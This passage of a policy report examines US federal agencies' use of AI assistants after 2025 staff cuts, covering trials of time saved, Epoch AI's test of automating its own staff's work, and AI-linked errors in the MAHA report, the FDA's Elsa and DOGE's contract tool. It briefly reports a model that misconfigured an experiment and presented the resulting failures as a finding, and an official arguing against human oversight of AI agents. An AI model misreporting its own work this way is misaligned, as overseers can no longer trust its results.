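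Survey response rates had also been falling for years. In 2024 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined the link between response rates and imputation, the practice of estimating missing data, at BLS. The response rate for the household survey behind the unemployment rate fell to a record low of 64 percent in November 2025, just below its pandemic low of 65 percent. The rate for a farm survey on planting plans fell from 44 to 38 percent in a year. The chair of the Agricultural Statistics Board blamed a growing lack of trust among farmers, and the agency plans to survey more of them. A larger sample reduces random error, but it won't correct the result if the farmers who refuse to answer plant different crops from those who respond.

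### What machine learning can take over

Statistical agencies used machine learning well before generative AI tools. BLS uses it to assign standard codes to written descriptions of workplace injuries, and the National Agricultural Statistics Service uses it to identify crops in satellite images. These tasks suit machine learning because staff have many past examples to train a model on and can check a sample of its answers.

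The software that fills in missing prices is simpler. It applies fixed rules, chosen by statisticians, in a fixed order. Statisticians could use machine learning to look for better predictors of a missing rent than the few that Loewenstein and colleagues tested. But the model would be trained on tenants who answered the survey, and predicting their rents accurately would not prove that it worked for tenants who didn't answer. A statistician would have to judge how the two groups differ, or design a follow-up survey to find out.

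A model might also have produced a better estimate for October 2025 than the assumption that rents did not change. BLS tries to measure the prices people paid in a month, not forecast them, so using such a model would change its policy as well as its software. Its statisticians had no time in November 2025 to test a model on past months or ask for public comment, but they could do both and have one ready before the next shutdown.

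Unusual answers need similar judgment. If an employer reports 50 workers after reporting 5,000 the month before, software can flag the change and draft an email asking about it. A person still has to decide from the reply whether the drop reflects a mass layoff, a typing error or a new payroll company that reports only one site.

BLS can also reduce its need for price collectors by buying data. In April 2025 it replaced its survey of leased cars and trucks with transaction records from a vendor, a change it expected to improve accuracy. Transaction records can be better than a small survey, and AI could help sort them. But a vendor may start covering different dealers or recording discounts differently, which could look like a change in prices. BLS needs staff who know the car market and the data well enough to notice when this happens.

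## AI tools arrive in thinned agencies

Agencies began giving chatbots to large numbers of staff in early 2025, as the first job cuts took effect. Some officials said AI would make up for the lost employees, and they said this most clearly about tax collection. Officials who cut analytic offices gave other reasons for the cuts.

### From GSA's chatbot to government-wide contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many contracts for the rest of the government, was an early adopter. Thomas Shedd, an ally of Elon Musk and the new head of GSA's technology office, told staff that the agency was pursuing an "AI-first strategy." He wanted the agency to automate internal tasks and work like a "startup software company," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future of Key Government*.

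Dataconomy (2025) reported that by March 2025 GSA was testing its own chatbot, GSAi, with 1,500 employees and might extend it to more than 10,000. WIRED's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* quoted one assessment that the tool was "about as good as an intern." Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting head, said nearly half of the agency's staff used it every day (FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*).

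GSA says everyday uses of its chatbot include drafting documents, summarizing meeting notes, writing first-draft code and finding policy guidance. Its AI strategy (GSA, 2025) also proposes using AI to draft market research summaries and plans for major purchases, and to find and correct errors in large administrative datasets. These proposed tasks are closer to analysis. For example, a contracting officer may rely on a market research summary to decide which companies could do a job.

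In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a shared platform on which agencies could try models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI had just agreed to supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency, and GSA made similar agreements for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three agreements were due to expire on September 30, 2026.

The Claude agreement was the first to run into trouble. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. Agencies had reported 25 uses of Claude in 2025, mostly at the State Department and HHS, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). An office that had built its routines around Claude would have had to change tools for reasons unrelated to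 Claude's performance.

In September 2026 GSA and OpenAI agreed on a new ChatGPT deal that runs through the end of 2028. Agencies now pay for what they use, at half the normal price per token, the small unit of text AI companies charge for. OpenAI also waived its license fee of $15 per user per month, which would come to $180 million a year for a million users. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, by OpenAI's count. The new deal also covers state, local and tribal governments. GSA had not announced renewals for Gemini or Claude by then.

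GSA says its software deals have saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. The civilian workforce is smaller than that, so the 3.5 million presumably includes the military. The discounts save money only on tools that agencies would otherwise have bought at full price.

Other agencies combined these deals with tools of their own:

- At OPM, more than 70 percent of staff used language models by September 2026, and they had four AI tools to choose from, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*.
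- The State Department has a chatbot called StateChat and a media monitoring tool called North Star. An official there estimated that StateChat saves people about two hours a week.
- The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said staff could give a generative AI tool background documents and ask it to draft a report that Congress requires, according to the website AI Directory.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had to relearn how to make Fogbank, allows only specific models so that staff know what to expect from them.

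### AI as a reason for cuts, and as a remedy

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to using AI to justify a cut. In May 2025 the administration proposed cutting the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) budget by about $2.5 billion, which Democrats said would hurt tax collection. Bessent replied that "through smarter IT, through this AI boom," the agency could "enhance collections," and noted that people take years to train for high-end audits, Lawder reported for Reuters. Some Republicans also seemed skeptical of the proposed cut, according to Government Executive's *Some Republicans question Trump's IRS budget cuts* (2025).

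Bessent was defending a cut the administration had already proposed, so his answer does not show that AI prompted it. The budget document said only that "technology improvements would increase IRS efficiency," according to the Tax Policy Center's *What Are The Trump Administration’s Intentions For The IRS’s Modernization?*. Bessent said most of the savings would come from the agency's technology budget, which he called "bloated," yet he was relying on better technology to replace lost capacity. These claims could be compatible if much of the technology spending was wasteful. But the IRS also lost 63 employees who had been working on AI, according to a GAO finding reported in FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026).

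At a later hearing, on a proposed cut of $1.4 billion, Bessent called the IRS a "digital-first agency." He said that 98 percent of returns now arrived online and that the cost of processing paper had fallen from $45 million to $20 million, Thomson Reuters reported. Online filing long predates generative AI, and the $25 million saving on paper is less than 2 percent of the proposed cut. The IRS also planned to hire about 2,200 employees to help process returns in the 2026 filing season, but had brought in only 50 by the end of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

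More often, officials described AI as a way to cope with cuts that had already happened. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for lost employees and called it the "number one thing that is going to help people mitigate the staffing shortages," in Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025). He wanted AI to gather the data people need to make decisions and present it clearly and quickly. He didn't name any analytic office, but gathering and presenting data is a large part of what junior analysts do.

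Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October 2026 that always having a person oversee AI tasks was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, but with minimal access to other systems and continuous network monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An official at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and argued for keeping people involved.

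Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who worked in the Biden administration, rejects using AI to replace the knowledge of fired experts. He said AI works well in government when employees lead its introduction, but that it was "very early days." His objection applies more to tacit knowledge than to routine tasks such as searching files.

Other officials presented AI as modernization, without connecting it to job cuts. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) describes the agency's projects as part of a race to make the United States the leader in AI. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), said AI could free employees to focus on questions that need humans.

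OPM Director Scott Kupor told the Miami Herald that the 2025 reductions were part of a "reshaping" that included removing low performers and hiring people with skills the government needs. He also wants a leaner government and started Tech Force, a two-year program that brings in engineers and data analysts with help from companies including OpenAI and Meta. In these statements, Kupor argues for a different workforce but does not claim that software can do the work of those who left.

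| Office | What officials said about AI | Relation to the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | It would improve tax collection | Defense of a proposed cut |
| Government as a whole | It would ease staffing shortages | Way to cope |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | A new AI tool would support the remaining staff | Way to cope |
| Department of Agriculture, IT | Agents would have to work with less human oversight | Way to cope |
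| EPA research office, Office of Net Assessment, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | No claim that it would replace analysts in the announcements of the cuts | Same period only |

Shedd introduced GSA's AI-first strategy with the words "as we decrease [the] overall size of the federal government," so he expected automation and a smaller workforce to go together. An unnamed AI expert asked WIRED whether giving everyone AI "legitimizes more layoffs." That suspicion is reasonable, but it is not evidence that GSA chose particular layoffs because of its chatbot.

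Nextgov/FCW's *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*, a commentary co-written by a former State Department adviser, calls the cuts at the foreign aid agency USAID "political, not technological." It says that after the cuts, the State Department presented AI as a way to achieve the development results that USAID's experts had delivered. This is a critic's description of the department's position, and it does not quote an official.

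For the analytic offices in the last row of the table, the only documented link between the cuts and AI is timing. The remaining analysts may still use AI to cover for missing colleagues, as Barbaccia hoped, but that would be a consequence of the cuts, not their cause.

### What the AI inventories count

Federal agencies listed 3,611 entries in the inventory of AI uses they sent OMB for 2025. Government Executive calculates that the total more than doubled in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) uses a higher figure for 2024 and finds growth of 69 percent. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it started including research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings also found that some agencies listed ordinary statistical software such as R and Stata.

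Many entries are also still plans. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's file, counts 1,040 uses in full operation, 440 in pilots and 1,479 at an earlier stage. It also lists the topics agencies chose, which the table below combines into broader groups.

| Topic | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, IT, procurement and cybersecurity | 961 | 27% |
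| Science | 758 | 21% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 8% |
| Health and medicine | 272 | 8% |
| Service delivery and benefits | 206 | 6% |
| Other topics, or none given | 1,129 | 31% |

About 206 uses therefore involve routine public services, although some health entries may too. The inventory has no category for analysis or drafting, so the number of those uses is unknown. The closest category is science, but much of it consists of NASA research projects.

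The reporting rules also keep most AI drafting out of the total of 3,611 individual uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial uses collectively, outside that total. These include writing first drafts of documents and briefings, improving written text and summarizing long reports. The US International Trade Commission, whose economists study trade for the president and Congress, listed no individual uses. Yet its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) says that it uses Microsoft's Copilot for first drafts and has between 1 and 100 users.

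The inventories also omit the Office of Net Assessment and the National Intelligence Council, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI used through DOGE as well.

GAO's older count of 282 generative AI uses divides them more clearly by purpose. Besides the 61 percent that supported internal work, about 15 percent (roughly 42 uses) involved government services and 9 percent health, according to a summary on the blog Fluent Nonsense. But "internal work" still includes both analysis, such as summarizing a study, and routine office tasks, such as writing an email.

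A few entries describe tasks that require judgment about policy. Part of HHS uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs. A tool can quickly find relevant words in thousands of grants, but someone has to decide whether a study of disease in different racial groups falls under the orders.

Agencies also depend heavily on outside companies. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in 63 percent of the roughly 1,600 entries that record who developed the tool. For tools in full operation, the share was 72 percent. Buying a good tool is often cheaper than building one, but the agency then needs employees who can test the vendor's claims.

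### Morale, training and the use of AI

OPM canceled its annual survey of federal employees in 2025. The Partnership for Public Service ran a similar survey late that year, and the 11,083 responses showed large declines in morale and engagement. The Government Executive commentary *Federal workforce trauma is creating a stumbling block for AI adoption* argues that demoralized and disengaged employees will resist AI. Its evidence for this comes from research on other workplaces and from online posts in which workers admitted exaggerating how much they used AI. It does not compare AI use between federal employees with high morale and those with low morale.

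Reported use at OPM and GSA suggests that low morale has not prevented adoption, though agency leaders supplied both figures and may have wanted to show success. Ueland said that more than three-quarters of the 24 largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. This looks too high, since several of the 24, including OPM and the National Science Foundation, have fewer than 10,000 employees. Access is also a poor measure of whether employees use a chatbot for analysis or to tidy up emails.

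Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies and suggests that the administration may have made employees more reluctant to use AI by linking it to DOGE's cuts. This is plausible because an economist who shows that a chatbot can do half of their job might get more time for difficult questions, or might be let go. After 2025, many would have had good reason to expect to lose their jobs.

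Training is a more practical obstacle. GSA offers courses on AI, but Brookings found that employees had limited incentives to attend because of other demands on their time. Those demands grow when a team loses people. The State Department has added AI to its training for new Foreign Service officers, including ways they should not use it. The Department of the Interior (2026) suggests rewarding employees for taking responsible risks with generative AI, while warning them about false answers and results they cannot trace to a source.

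Agencies also lost some of the specialists who could have helped. Job postings that asked for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but Brookings found only 160 postings for full-time AI roles from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026. Many of the people hired in 2024 were still on probation when agencies began dismissing probationary employees, although nobody has published a count of the AI specialists who left.

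## What government trials of AI assistants measured

Most government trials of AI assistants have asked staff to estimate how much time they saved. A few have also compared work done with and without AI, which is better evidence on whether a tool can take over part of an analyst's job. The large trials in Australia, Pennsylvania, Britain and Japan did not test whether a smaller team could do a larger team's work without losing quality. The closest test with current models was in 2026, when Epoch AI, a private research group, tried to automate its own staff's work.

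### Two Australian trials from 2024

Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), compared a language model with its own staff in January and February 2024. It hired Amazon Web Services to test how well a model could summarize submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to ASIC's description, quoted by interest.co.nz. Amazon tried several models and then had one summarize five submissions, Asia Financial reported. Riotact (2024) identifies the model as Meta's Llama2-70B, which was instructed to focus on references to ASIC and explain them.

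Ten ASIC employees did the same task as the model, with similar instructions. Reviewers scored the summaries without knowing that a machine had written some of them. The human summaries scored 81 percent and the model's 47 percent, according to a press account quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The employees did much better than the model at finding references to ASIC in a long document. Reviewers noticed false information and misplaced context in the model's summaries.

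This design was better than that of most later trials because the reviewers judged finished work without knowing who had produced it. But the scores are mainly of historical interest, because the test covered one task and five documents, and the model was far weaker than those available to agencies in 2026. Information Age reported that ASIC expected later models to do better.

Also in 2024, more than 2,000 employees at over 50 Australian agencies tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* draws on surveys, consultations and six agencies' internal evaluations. Participants worried about depending on one vendor, and one feared that Copilot "could cause myself and colleagues to lack deep knowledge of topics." Surveys are a poor way to detect that kind of loss, because people may not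 notice that they are learning less.

### Minutes saved in Pennsylvania and Britain

Pennsylvania began a pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for businesses, in January 2024. The 175 participants came from 14 state agencies and included lawyers and construction project managers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In exit surveys, they estimated that they used ChatGPT for an average of 35 minutes a day and that this saved them about 95 minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025). By these estimates, work that took 35 minutes with ChatGPT would have taken 130 without it. That is plausible for a first draft, but people rarely know how long a task would have taken if they had done it another way.

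The participants in Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot had volunteered, and only 136 of them gave feedback. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that the participants did not represent the state's workforce. Government Technology reported that they used ChatGPT most often for writing, including emails, and that its answers often needed more nuance or corrections. The pilot therefore gives little information about analysis. In February 2026, Massachusetts announced that it would offer ChatGPT to its entire executive branch of 40,000 people, more than 200 times the size of Pennsylvania's pilot.

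The British government ran a much larger trial from October to December 2024, in which 20,000 employees at 12 organizations, including the Office for National Statistics, had Copilot licenses. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on 7,115 survey responses. Respondents chose a range of minutes, and the evaluators used the midpoint of each range. They counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, which may have understated the largest savings.

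The survey also reached too few people who had stopped using Copilot or never started. Only 2 percent of respondents had not used it, while Microsoft's data showed that about 20 percent of license holders were inactive in a typical month. If those inactive people saved no time and the rest resembled the respondents, the average time saved would be about 21 minutes.

Savings were broadly similar across professions, but policy teams had trouble using Copilot for nuanced work and for sources with conflicting opinions. An analyst's hardest work often involves such sources. Participants who tried Copilot's agents, which can search a folder of files, found that the agents had difficulty identifying which documents their answers came from.

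Another British trial estimated that AI saved each official 56 minutes a day. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the trial's evaluators warned that participants' estimates for different tasks might overlap, which would exaggerate the total. The evaluators also had not followed the same participants from one survey to the next.

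The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs much of Britain's benefits system, tried harder to correct for such problems. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 employees who had no license. The department's economists adjusted for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. They found larger savings on two of those tasks, 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails, so the 19 minutes may be an average per task rather than a daily total.

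The comparison group is an improvement, but the trial still relied on people's own estimates. The department also gave licenses to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and did not measure how long their work took beforehand. Statistical adjustments can't fully account for the differences between people who asked for Copilot and those who did not.

Of the users who saved time, 89 percent spent at least some of it on other work. One described progress on important projects that would otherwise have had to wait. That would help an understaffed office, but it does not reduce salary costs. A few users found that checking Copilot's output used up the time it had saved.

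### A comparison of finished work

Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 employees for the last three months of 2024, choosing about 30 percent of them at random. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), uses diaries in which 300 of the employees recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

The evaluators then corrected these estimates by counting as a loss any time people spent on Copilot output they threw away, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, while the saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The corrected savings for all kinds of task add up to roughly 25 minutes per person per working day, close to the result of the cross-government trial.

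The department also watched six employees do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Another analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 for accuracy and quality, without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
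| Summarizing reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

Copilot users summarized reports more than three times as fast and more accurately. In Excel, they were slower and less accurate, although employees who kept diaries had reported saving time on data analysis. This mismatch between the diaries and the Excel results is a good reason to distrust surveys of time saved. But only 11 people took part, so one unusually skilled or careless participant could have changed the results, and the department advised using them only to supplement its other findings.

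The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement. They wrote that productivity was "not a key aim" and that they had collected little data on it, so their finding is only weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. Employees in legal and policy jobs said Copilot was less useful to them than to colleagues in human resources or communications, because legal and policy work required more context and attention to exact wording.

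### Results published in 2026

Some evaluations published in 2026 tested much older tools. The Department for Work and Pensions published its results in January 2026, ten months after its trial ended. The Department for Business and Trade published its evaluation of Redbox, an AI tool it had developed itself, in September 2026. That trial also ended in March 2025, according to the department's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026).

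By February 2026 the department had turned Redbox into DBT Assist, which handles specific, repeatable tasks such as checking the quality of papers for ministers and extracting information about companies from internal databases (Department for Business and Trade, 2026). This is a sensible change because, for such tasks, an office can decide in advance what a correct answer looks like and count the mistakes.

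In the first survey of users of Gennai, the Japanese government's AI system, 54.4 percent of respondents said they saved at least an hour a week on work they did with it. The Digital Agency, which runs Gennai, put the average saving at about 1.83 hours a week, or 22 minutes per working day, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). Nearly a third of respondents rarely or never used the system.

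Japan is also trying AI on work closer to analysis. On October 29, 2026, the Digital Agency offered about 180,000 employees a prototype that helps draft answers to questions in the Diet, Japan's parliament. According to AiSeek's *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026), the agency planned to examine the quality of the drafts during that parliamentary session and introduce the full version in January 2027. Testing the drafts' quality could show more than another survey of time saved, especially if reviewers don't know which drafts involved AI.

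AI training from InnovateUS has reached 250,000 public employees. Its first report found encouraging results for their confidence after training, but the effect on their everyday work has not yet been measured, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that tests AI models on 206 professional tasks. It deliberately excludes government in favor of fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as finance, law and biology.

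### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI studies trends in AI. Like government analysts, its researchers plan studies, analyze data and decide which findings matter. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. Graders judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. They scored each task with a rubric listing what a good answer must do. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

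In the round published in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65 percent each. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of its test runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader familiar with such experiments would probably suspect the setup first, but a less experienced one might accept the finding.

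Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on a model as the only reviewer of its own drafts.

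A model that scores 82 percent on average cannot necessarily do 82 percent of a job. For example, a draft report could meet 18 of the 20 items on a rubric, including correct sums and clear charts, but miss the main finding and its cause. That draft would score 90 percent and still give the reader the wrong answer.

Epoch's standard may also be stricter than it sounds, because managers often send back human drafts too. A draft that needs revision can still be useful, but the test did not establish whether a researcher could fix the model's draft faster than writing a new one. It also covered only one employer, whose tasks differ from those of an intelligence council or a statistical agency. It is still better evidence on whether AI can replace staff than the government surveys, because people who knew the work judged what current models produced.

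These results may soon be out of date. Epoch published its two rounds about three weeks apart, and the best average score rose 17 points between them. If the tasks were similar, a model could meet the standard on some of them within months. But the remaining items may be the hardest, so progress from 82 to 100 percent could be slower.

### Why 26 minutes does not remove a job

A British civil servant who works 7.5 hours a day and saves 26 minutes has saved:

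26 ÷ (7.5 × 60) = 5.8 percent of the day

The time saved across 20,000 employees equals the working time of about 1,160 people. Each person saved only a few minutes at a time, so this does not mean the government could have cut 1,160 jobs.

Suppose an office has 17 analysts who each cover a different subject, and an AI assistant saves each of them 26 minutes a day. Together they save about seven hours and 20 minutes a day, nearly one person's working day. If the office cuts the analyst who covers farm prices, the other 16 each have 26 minutes a day to cover that person's work, and none of them knows the subject. They also lose the time they had been spending on better analysis or overdue projects.

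It is unclear whether people subtracted checking time when they estimated their savings. If they did not, and checking took ten minutes a day, the net saving would be 16 minutes, or 3.6 percent of the working day. The office would then need 28 analysts to save one full day of work each day.

The same calculation gives very different results across trials. It assumes a 7.5-hour day for every trial and counts the Department for Work and Pensions' 19 minutes as a daily total.

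| Trial | Minutes saved a day | Share of the day | People needed to save one full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 95 | 21% | 5 |
| UK cross-government | 26 | 5.8% | 17 |
| Japan | 22 | 4.9% | 20 |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | 19 | 4.2% | 24 |

Small time savings can reduce staffing. If 1,000 employees process identical forms and each becomes 5.8 percent faster, a manager can redistribute the forms and leave some vacancies unfilled. Redistributing work is much harder in an analytic office, where people's knowledge is less interchangeable.

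A tool that takes over a whole task could also free up time in larger blocks. If a monthly set of charts takes one person two days and a model can make it reliably, the office gains those two days at once. Epoch's approach of asking which whole tasks a model can do is therefore more useful for planning staff numbers than an average of minutes saved.

### Which analytic tasks the evidence supports handing over

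The evidence is strongest for summaries and first drafts that someone who knows the material can compare with the original. Copilot did better on report summaries in the business department's small test, and 85 percent of Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions rated its meeting notes as good or very good. Those users were more cautious about its answers on unfamiliar subjects. An office could also use AI for routine charts, as Epoch has partly done, if someone checks a sample.

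Well-defined data work is a promising next step. Copilot did badly in Excel in 2024, but coding and data analysis were among the tasks that the 2026 models did relatively well. An agency could test a model on last year's tables before using it on this year's. The agency would still need staff who could interpret unusual results.

The evidence does not support leaving a model to choose the research question, decide between conflicting sources or identify the main finding. EPA scientists made choices like these when they set safe doses, and the National Intelligence Council did so when agencies disagreed about Tren de Aragua. A model may still help by suggesting objections or explanations, as long as an analyst can judge them.

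### How to test whether AI can replace analysts

A better trial would compare finished work. An agency could take a few hundred real requests, such as questions from Congress or a minister, and assign them at random to three kinds of team: one without AI, one of the same size with AI, and a smaller one with AI. Comparing the first two would show how much the tool helped, and comparing the last two would show whether the people removed had contributed something the tool could not.

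Specialists would grade each answer without knowing which team had written it. They would record serious errors separately from awkward wording, because an average quality score can hide a rare but disastrous mistake. The agency would count everyone's hours, including the time managers spent on checking and corrections. It would also have to include reluctant users, since a staff cut affects people who would never have volunteered for an AI trial.

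Such a trial would have to be large because serious errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of reports normally contain a serious error, and the rate rises to 4 percent with a smaller team using AI. Under the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,140 reports from each kind of team to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial with a few hundred requests could detect large changes in speed and overall quality, but not a doubling of serious errors. An office that writes 50 reports a year would have to pool its results with those of many other offices.

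The trial should also last long enough to test the staff's own knowledge. After a year, the agency could ask each team an unfamiliar question and have its members defend their answer, without using AI, to specialists. A small team might do well on routine reports because its members still remember how they did the work before the tool arrived, so the agency should also test people who joined later.

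## Government rules and reports drafted with AI

Some federal officials used AI to choose contracts to cancel and to propose deletions from regulations without waiting for trials. Reporters, agency employees and researchers found most of the errors that became public, including references to studies that did not exist.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On May 22, 2025, a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on chronic disease in children. It cited more than 500 studies and other sources, and Kennedy called its science "gold-standard." A week later, the NOTUS article *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of the sources did not appear to exist.

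The reporters contacted the listed authors, checked the journals' tables of contents and searched for the exact titles. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report listed under her name. A search for the title of a paper on asthma drugs found only the report. The report also misused real studies. It cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had not examined therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

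Officials refused to say who wrote the MAHA report, according to The Week's *White House tackles fake citations in MAHA report*, so it is also unclear who was meant to check it. When a reporter asked whether the authors had used AI, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said she couldn't "speak to that," Food Ingredients First reported. But PolitiFact described markers in the references that OpenAI's software can leave. These are good evidence that someone used AI to find or format sources, but they do not show whether AI wrote the text.

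A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors" and said the substance of the report had not changed. Officials replaced all seven missing sources and changed at least 18 citations, but NOTUS found that some of the replacements were wrong too. One new source cited on treating children covered only adults. The new source on asthma was a real study of one Medicaid program in Texas, and its author, Harold Farber, had already told the reporters that generalizing from it nationwide would be "a tremendous leap of faith." The White House also stopped marking its corrections.

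The faulty replacements are more worrying than the nonexistent studies because anyone can check whether a paper exists, with software to help, but judging whether it supports a claim requires knowledge of the field. Officials also appear to have looked for sources to fit sentences they had already published.

### The FDA's chatbot Elsa

In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff Elsa, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude. The agency said Elsa was already speeding up reviews of clinical trial plans and helping choose which sites to inspect. Some employees found it accurate and helpful, while others got wrong answers, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (2025).

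In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One of CNN's sources said "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

Employees had to check Elsa's answers themselves. A reviewer interviewed for NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* said Elsa had quoted made-up FDA guidance so believably that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft messages that cited guidance to drug companies. Elsa also couldn't access the internet or agency files, which made it less useful for reviewing drugs.

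The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. An HHS spokesperson said that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training. NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported that Commissioner Marty Makary said staff did not have to use AI tools.

Most of these accounts come from unnamed employees, and none identifies a drug that the FDA approved or rejected because of an invented study. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was enthusiastic about AI at the agency. He thought it could take over tedious tasks and give reviewers more time to look for fabricated data in companies' submissions.

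### DOGE's tool for canceling veterans' contracts

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on March 17, 2025. By the next day he had built a tool that used OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable," meaning the VA could cancel them.

ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts, who all considered it flawed. The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. Lavingia had told it to spare direct patient care but had not told it which contracts the law required. It marked internet service as something the VA could cancel.

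It also wrongly valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $34 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the list by price would have revealed the repeated figure, and the correct values were in public databases.

Lavingia gave VA employees a list with more than 2,000 contracts marked for cancellation. He said that they corrected the values and that no contract was canceled without human review. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many employees could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defense to 255 characters.

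ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The tool may not have caused those cancellations, since the VA ended nearly 600 contracts in all and did not explain its choices. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Senators later called for a federal watchdog to investigate.

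### DOGE's tool for deleting regulations

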